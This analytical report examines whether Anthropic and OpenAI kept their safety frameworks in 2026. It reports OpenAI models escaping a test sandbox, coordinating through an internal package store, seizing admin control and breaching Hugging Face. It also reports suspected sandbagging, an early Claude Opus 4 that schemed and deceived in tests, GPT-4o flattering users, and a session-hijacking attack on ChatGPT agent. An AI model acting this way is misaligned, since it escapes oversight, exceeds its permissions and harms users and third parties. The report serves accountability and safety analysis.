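Daily use may well be better evidence than a test, since people who work with a model for weeks see mistakes that a short task wouldn't reveal. But outsiders have to trust the company's account of that use. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. In its later system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also considers how fast its models' overall scores are rising, which outsiders can at least follow.

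OpenAI has relied more on tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one test asked the model to reproduce changes that engineers had made to OpenAI's own code. Another used 20 real problems that had each held up a major project at the company for at least a day. The model scored close to its predecessors on the first test and slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex on the second, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the High threshold for AI research.

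That conclusion was probably right, but the second result is odd for a model that was clearly better at coding. With 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points, so a slight drop could be chance. The model could also have underperformed deliberately, as Apollo had seen it do elsewhere. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to examine the problems that the older model had solved and the newer one hadn't.

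### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI handled two uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also had no reliable test of long-range autonomy, its term for the ability to work alone for long periods, but it assumed the model lacked this ability and so did not apply one of the safeguards it lists for High models.

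The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. These safeguards should stop the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while staff use it. According to the framework, a model that combines strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy could get around the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

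Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project accused it of leaving out the misalignment safeguards and so breaking its own framework, which a new Californian law required it to follow. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

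OpenAI had already set out this reading in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. OpenAI had started monitoring its internal models five months earlier, but it reviewed their actions only afterwards. It conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safety of internal use.

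The critics denied that the text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria unclear "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". Mowshowitz also found the passage unambiguous, as did Steven Adler, who investigated the case separately. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The danger the framework describes requires both abilities, and a model that soon gets stuck without human help is unlikely to carry out a long sabotage campaign. A separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any area, which could mean that OpenAI intended the report for models with both abilities.

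But another part of the framework is hard to reconcile with it. That part lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks on its own. This suggests that OpenAI would demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of assessing the safeguards, rather than treat it as a reason to skip the assessment.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it still had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that it didn't. The evidence that OpenAI published is mixed:

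- **Terminal-Bench.** This test of work on a computer's command line is the only proxy that the system card names. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77 percent, up from 64 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI gave no score that would have counted as autonomous.
- **Government testing.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
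- **Outside testing.** The security company Irregular gave the model a set of attacks with several stages, in which it had to plan and recover from setbacks. It completed none of them.

The definitions cause OpenAI a further problem. Its framework describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack. In the same system card, OpenAI says it can't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. Long-range autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack calls for it, but the two abilities overlap so much that it is difficult to see how OpenAI could be unsure about one and confident about the other.

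Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI can't rule out High autonomy, it should treat the model as having it, as it did for cyber. This would have been more cautious, but it would have required OpenAI to have adequate protection for a tool its own engineers used every day.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had criticised the improvised way Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6, which was released on the same day. Calvin agreed, but replied that the criticism applied "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy. Neither company still had tests that could rule out an ability, so both relied on the opinion of their own staff.

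The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Those models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and the Midas Project's founder asked Nolan "where are the safeguards now". The breach involved later models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but after it OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as a reason to omit the safeguards for its newest models.

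No independent body existed to settle the dispute before OpenAI's release, as Gallagher points out in an article that draws on the Midas Project's own tracking. California's attorney general could investigate afterwards, but the office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was.

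## What happens to the rules when they become costly to keep?

When a rule becomes hard to keep, AI companies have usually rewritten it or interpreted it more leniently. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI kept its text and relied on its own interpretation. Anthropic more often changes the text. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking that promise, and it kept the safeguards it was already using.

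### Amendments and the models around them

The table lists the main amendments since late 2024, each with the closest related event.

| Date | Framework | Main changes | Closest related event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Wider competitor clause, less frequent tests, new duty to show that models are well short of thresholds | Opus 4 gets ASL-3 under that duty seven months later |
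| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | None known |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Two thresholds, new competitor clause, persuasion removed | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High three months later |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider | Anthropic activates ASL-3 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Pause promise dropped, Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Staff begin using Mythos Preview the same day |
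| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold reworded | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview five days later |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Lower thresholds added, security standard raised | None known |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | None known |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Novel weapons threshold reworded | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks later |

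Four of Anthropic's amendments (2.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3) came within two weeks of a model release or finding they could affect. This timing proves little by itself, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any date falls near a release. The timing matters less than whether the new wording could have changed a finding or made a standard easier to meet.

Version 2.2 made it easier to meet the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of thieves Anthropic's defences have to stop. Before the change, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Afterwards it excluded all state-compromised insiders, and also sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic called the revision minor. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, has said that people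 at the company understood "ASL-3 security" in different ways, including an achievable but unambitious one and a more ambitious one that was out of reach. The change looks like a small retreat, because it moved the text towards the achievable version just before Anthropic had to meet the standard, and Anthropic added no other protection to compensate.

Version 3.1 is harder to judge. The threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic wrote that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it had meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve. It said the edit didn't significantly change the policy. But some staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 had put their own productivity gains far above 100 percent, so a model might already have passed the threshold under the reading Anthropic ruled out. Those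 estimates were unreliable, and faster researchers don't double the pace of progress if they still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's reading is the better measure of danger, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

Some amendments made the rules stricter. Until October 2024, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Because of that requirement, Opus 4 kept its ASL-3 safeguards.

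OpenAI rewrote its framework before any of its models had tested the new rules. The rewrite moved persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's other policies, such as its limits on using ChatGPT for political campaigning. It also listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research but set no threshold for it. Without a threshold, OpenAI was free to decide for itself ten months later whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need more safeguards.

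### What version 3.0 removed and added

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has no general promise of this kind. It contains two narrower promises to delay, which apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

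Anthropic also moved its most demanding security standard, designed to stop states from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Now the company begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

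Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. It kept a threshold close to the higher one, with weaker consequences.

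This may have mattered less than the dates suggest. Anthropic had already published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the lower threshold would have required something similar. Still, the company removed the threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models had not reached it.

Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a passage that said Anthropic was still assessing cyberattacks. Anthropic gave no reason, but GovAI suggests it may no longer have expected these risks to lead to catastrophe. If so, that judgement looked doubtful within six weeks, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

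Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a Roadmap of safety goals in place of its promise to pause. Its August report lists further changes to the policy, including changes to what the company may redact.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on, because the public faces the risk from every company's models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

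Karnofsky added that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He expected that stopping to raise the alarm would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He also thought that the leader in a race is the most credible one to propose a draw, which is a reason to stay in front while arguing for regulation.

Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a RAND judgement that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic mostly recommends the level below. But Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic could protect its models from state attackers in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily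 that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years.

The argument about incentives is the most persuasive. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had reached a higher threshold could have stopped development for years, which explains the pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that models fell short. Staff can be more candid if the consequences are milder.

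The results so far are mixed. Anthropic has since raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models, but it also reworded its threshold for novel weapons once its models arguably met the old wording.

Karnofsky also drew a lesson from the safeguards that had worked. To make its models hard to jailbreak, Anthropic needed many teams to cooperate. Engineers had to build classifiers into its products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions got blocked, and partners selling Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. He credits the policy with getting all of them to treat this as a priority. He thinks it worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable, while the goal of stopping state hackers was so remote that it distorted planning. This is a good argument for setting achievable targets for staff, but it isn't a reason for the company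 to keep building more powerful models when it misses them.

### How firm the promise was

Anthropic's defenders point out that the old promise always had an exception, often called the escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. Version 2.0 widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

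GovAI concludes that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Mowshowitz replies that it read like an exception for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. He is right about the difference, because the clause depended on what a competitor was doing, and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the old text until a rival met the condition. Karnofsky considered that option and said it wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he wanted teams to start planning around achievable goals immediately.

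Anthropic's staff had also described the promise as firm. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions for pausing, not promising that they would never change.

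Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks critics took Hubinger's comment out of context. But he concedes that the first version of the policy and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 gave a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

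Karnofsky has a better record on this than his colleagues. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, and he suggested exceptions for competition in his 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment. Habryka and Thomas agree that he was consistent. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of people who made important plans based on those promises. But he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken it as one, and Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years.

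Several of the critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise, and their complaint is mainly about how far its next one can be trusted. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held responsible for having made it. Mowshowitz largely agreed and thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule.

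### What a broken promise costs

People commit to rules in advance because they expect to be tempted to break them later. If a company can withdraw a promise once it expects the promise to be hard to keep, outsiders get little protection in the cases they care about most. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy at will, pointing out that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. A process that slow would stop a hasty change, but not one that the company's leaders wanted and had time to plan.

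GovAI identifies another loss. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead won't have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear lines, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

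The effect on regulation is disputed. Karnofsky has found that governments are more willing to require practices that companies already follow, so he wants companies to adopt many useful safeguards that don't slow them down much. Mowshowitz thinks the same observation means companies should make firm commitments. Both could be right about different rules. A government can require a filter that already works, but it will find it harder to require a pause that the most safety-minded company has called impractical.

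GovAI also feared that competitors would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. There is little sign of this so far. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks two months later, although it can still make exceptions. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August under a rule it could have tried to rewrite. OpenAI's promised revision will be a better test, because the company now knows how much its Critical threshold can hold it back.

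### Learning or retreat?

A company should be able to change its rules when it learns something, so an amendment isn't necessarily a retreat. The timing of version 3.0 is partly in Anthropic's favour, because it acted before a model had reached the higher thresholds, which is more honest than changing the rule in the week of a release. But it expected to reach them soon, and its reasons were largely about cost. It didn't argue that the dangers were smaller than it had thought or that weaker security would be enough, and it still recommends the stronger protections for the industry.

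Anthropic gave its staff far more notice of the changes than it gave the public. Thomas says that many employees could see early discussion of a new approach in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text circulated widely inside the company for at least three months. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before publication. For most of that time, outsiders had no reason to think the pause promise was in doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 under the old policy, while the person advising the company on that policy was already pushing to replace it. The current policy still allows Anthropic to publish an amendment on the day it takes effect.

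The replacement gives the public more information but restrains Anthropic less. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. But the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI calls "grading its own homework". Version 3.2 reduced this problem a little by giving the trust more power over outside reviews.

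Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which is the best evidence against calling version 3.0 a plain retreat. The protections it gave up were ones it had not yet built.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw less to lose, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. None of these would have required a pause or a competitor's cooperation. Since Anthropic made no such promises, it seems to have given up more than its argument about competition justified.

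### Slowing down without a rule

Anthropic did slow down later in the year. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and paused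 the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the promise didn't mean going ahead regardless. But it also casts some doubt on the argument that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and the political climate had changed since February. OpenAI had also slowed down by then, so Anthropic was no longer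 acting entirely alone.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have played some part. Eleven days before the announcement, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Criticism from AI safety researchers was also growing, and the company had just listed on the stock market.

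In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt the company. A six-week pause is a borderline case. In his December reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term. He still considers its safety standards far too low, so he doubts that other companies become much safer by copying them.

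Amodei hasn't returned to the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for laws that would slow every company. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei says he will extend the training delay if necessary, but Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough. The company would have made that judgement under the old policy too, but outsiders could have compared it with a standard written before the model existed.

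## Were warnings acted on before known incidents?

Companies have acted on some warnings, mainly when an outside tester showed them a specific flaw that they could fix before a release. They mostly carried on in the best-known cases where heeding a warning would have meant stopping or delaying work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had at least four warnings before the break-in. Work continued after three of them, and after the fourth OpenAI restarted its tests within two days.

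### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models escaped an environment that should have kept them offline and apart from each other, and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who received it | What they decided | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months before July | Two employees wrote that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Top executives | Tests had to move fast so that models could come out on time | No new security measures, according to the employees |
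| Late May | Models were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI hasn't said | Leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the messages |
| 27 June | A model was scanning the research network | On-call responders | The test run need not stop | A week later, the models' activity knocked out an internal service |
| 5 July | Models had taken administrator control of that service | Incident responders and their leaders | Repair the service, then restart tests on 7 July | Models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |

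The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, although responders had already worked out much of what was going wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, responders had traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that models were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board and as a route through the network.

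OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One possible reason is that staff expected a hacking test to produce some hacking and thought the model was just overdoing the exercise. They may also have believed the activity was confined to OpenAI's own network.

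But OpenAI had built its network controls partly to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, and using a software store as a route through the network brings a model closer to sending such traffic. OpenAI's own safety framework also described how a model with strong hacking skills could get around the systems that contain it. The on-call staff could have been seeing the early steps of a published threat model, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone connected the two.

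By 5 July the problem was obvious because Artifactory had stopped working. Over two days, staff took it offline, revoked the models' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported one of them to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and models were back on the internet within about a day.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. An internal team had seen it in late May, and responders had described it eight days before the outage alert. OpenAI's repairs wiped the board only as a side effect. The leaders therefore thought they were dealing with a break-in to one piece of software. They might have decided differently had they known that models had spent weeks helping each other get past their restrictions. Restarting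 the tests was probably the worst of these decisions, since OpenAI could have avoided it simply by leaving them switched off.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then took about a week to learn what its models had done. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led staff to discover the models' role on 20 July, and this time they stopped the test. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Its wider training pauses also came only after the breach.

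### Undelivered warnings and overruled ones

A warning can fail because it never reaches anyone who can act on it, or because someone who can act on it hears it and decides to go ahead anyway. According to OpenAI, the late-May observation never reached the leaders who dealt with the outage. The company hasn't said whether the team reported it to anyone.

The two employees' emails reached top executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened copy of a New York Times story, says the Times viewed the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The complaint, as reported, was about monitoring in general rather than models breaking out, which made it easier to set aside. It was still a good complaint, because poor monitoring is a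 large part of why the breach went unnoticed for a week.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions. The summary does not name the executives who received the emails.

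The 27 June alert falls between the two. It reached people whose advice affected whether the run continued, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone more senior heard about it.

These failures need different remedies. OpenAI is writing a protocol that lists which model behaviours staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between models, and which teams must be involved. The protocol will also "clarify decision rights" for pausing work and approving a restart, which suggests that those rights were unclear in July. The protocol should help with a warning like the one in May. OpenAI has also set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert or pausing the work. That limit would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders had already established that the alert was real. Neither measure would have done much to help the two employees, whose warning reached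 the company's leaders, who put the release date first.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the system's detection of this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so the comparison makes the system look better than it is. Staff had found the message board two weeks before the breach without the new system, so the lack of an alert mattered less than the lack of a reason to stop the test.

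Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full account of these decisions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they studied the models' behaviour, and only from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late-May observation.

Inquiries opened by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general may get further. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry that inquiries into "rogue" models could help the company defend itself, and they want investigators to look at management's choices. They are right at least about the warnings, because studying the models can explain why they attacked Hugging Face but not why people who had seen the early signs let the tests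 go on.

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and denies punishing them for speaking about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the cause. But if employees believe that raising a concern could get them fired, they will give fewer warnings, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

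### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model praised bad ideas and could encourage users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI described the decision in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the testers hadn't named it as the problem. The company relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

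The people deciding on the release considered the testers' warning and overruled it. Their reasoning was understandable, because a vague sense that something is wrong is hard to weigh against a trial in which users liked the product, and testers presumably have doubts about many updates that turn out fine. But people tend to like flattery, so a flattering model would do well in a trial that measured whether users liked it. OpenAI discounted the testers' judgment, which was the only source of evidence that could have revealed the problem.

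OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. This makes it easier for testers to stop a release over a problem they can't measure, but OpenAI still decides which concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

### Rushed tests and a skipped review

An earlier complaint concerned the same model, GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, a few months after adopting the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressed to finish the framework's new tests in about a week, to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already set. One person told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and that "we basically failed at the process." A member of the team responsible for the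 tests said the team had completed them, but on a squeezed schedule. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Those tests were for severe dangers such as help with weapons, and nobody has linked a disaster of that kind to GPT-4o. The staff may still have been right about the process, because a week of hurried testing is more likely to miss something, even if there was nothing to find in this model. The case gets less attention than the Hugging Face breach because it turned out well, but the decision looks much like the executives' reply to the two employees two years later, in that OpenAI's leaders kept to a release schedule both times when staff wanted more care.

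A company can also avoid a warning by skipping the review that might produce one. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. It later confirmed that the test had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

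The Indian test skipped review, so the board had no chance to object and nobody had to overrule it. A search for ignored warnings would miss cases like this, because a skipped review leaves no warning to find.

### Warnings that companies heeded

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave an early version to Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often in tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, either publicly or internally. Anthropic found that the model was too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because staff had accidentally left out some of the intended training data. They corrected this and released a later version, which Anthropic judged to be much better behaved.

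Anthropic clearly took an outsider's advice here, but it gave up little by following it. Apollo had tested a model that Anthropic was still training, and Anthropic is not known to have delayed the launch. The system card gives Apollo's results only for that early version, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests for the released model.

Government testers have had similar successes. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attack early versions of the classifiers that guard its models against misuse. One of the jailbreaks they found was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching that one flaw. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that this work had included tests before the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

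OpenAI also reported a fast repair that month, but to a product already on sale, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. American testers had found two security flaws in it. The flaws seemed useless on their own because of other protections, but the testers combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

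All these testers could demonstrate a particular failure, and the companies could fix it without giving up a product. The doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 were vague, and the staff who wanted more time in 2024 were asking for a later launch. Precision may have helped, but the responders on 27 June also had a fairly precise finding, and the test still went on. How much a company had to give up may explain more than how precise the warning was, but the two are hard to separate with so few cases and with companies choosing which successes to publicise.

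### How hindsight distorts the record

People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving each group a different ending. People rated the ending they had been given as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know it.

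Hindsight bias affects judgements about the Hugging Face breach, as it does judgements about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the signs together, but staff saw them one at a time, among other alerts. OpenAI makes a similar defence when it writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is fair to the May team, which may have seen only an oddity in one training run. It is a weaker defence of the decision on 27 June. By then, responders had confirmed that models were misusing an internal service, which was enough to show that the isolation had partly failed, even to someone who did not foresee an attack on another company.

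Starting from incidents also leaves out every warning that came to nothing. For example, a hypothetical company might receive 1,000 internal warnings in a year, carry on after 950 of them and have five incidents, each preceded by one of those 950. An investigator who looks only at the incidents will find that the company ignored a warning every time. But carrying on led to an incident in only five of 950 cases, about 0.5 percent. If the company had stopped work after each of those 950 warnings, 945 of the stops would have prevented no incident.

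Stopping the run on 27 June still looks like the better decision, even without knowing what happened next. If a pause always prevents the incident, pausing after all 950 warnings is worthwhile as long as an incident does more than 190 times as much harm as a pause. Pausing one test run for a day does little harm, while the breach lost OpenAI weeks of training on its newest models and also harmed Hugging Face, so the ratio could easily have been higher than that. The responders had also confirmed their alert, so the chance of serious trouble was presumably well above the average for all alerts.

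The two employees' general complaint is harder to judge this way. Acting on it might have meant slowing every test for months, which is far more disruptive than one pause. Outsiders also don't know how many similar complaints executives had received about problems that never occurred.

No company has published the numbers needed for a real version of this calculation. METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or produced fake results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This counts incidents rather than warnings, so it doesn't show how often staff saw something similar and nothing came of it. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, as Axios notes, but the public doesn't know what warnings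 their staff had.

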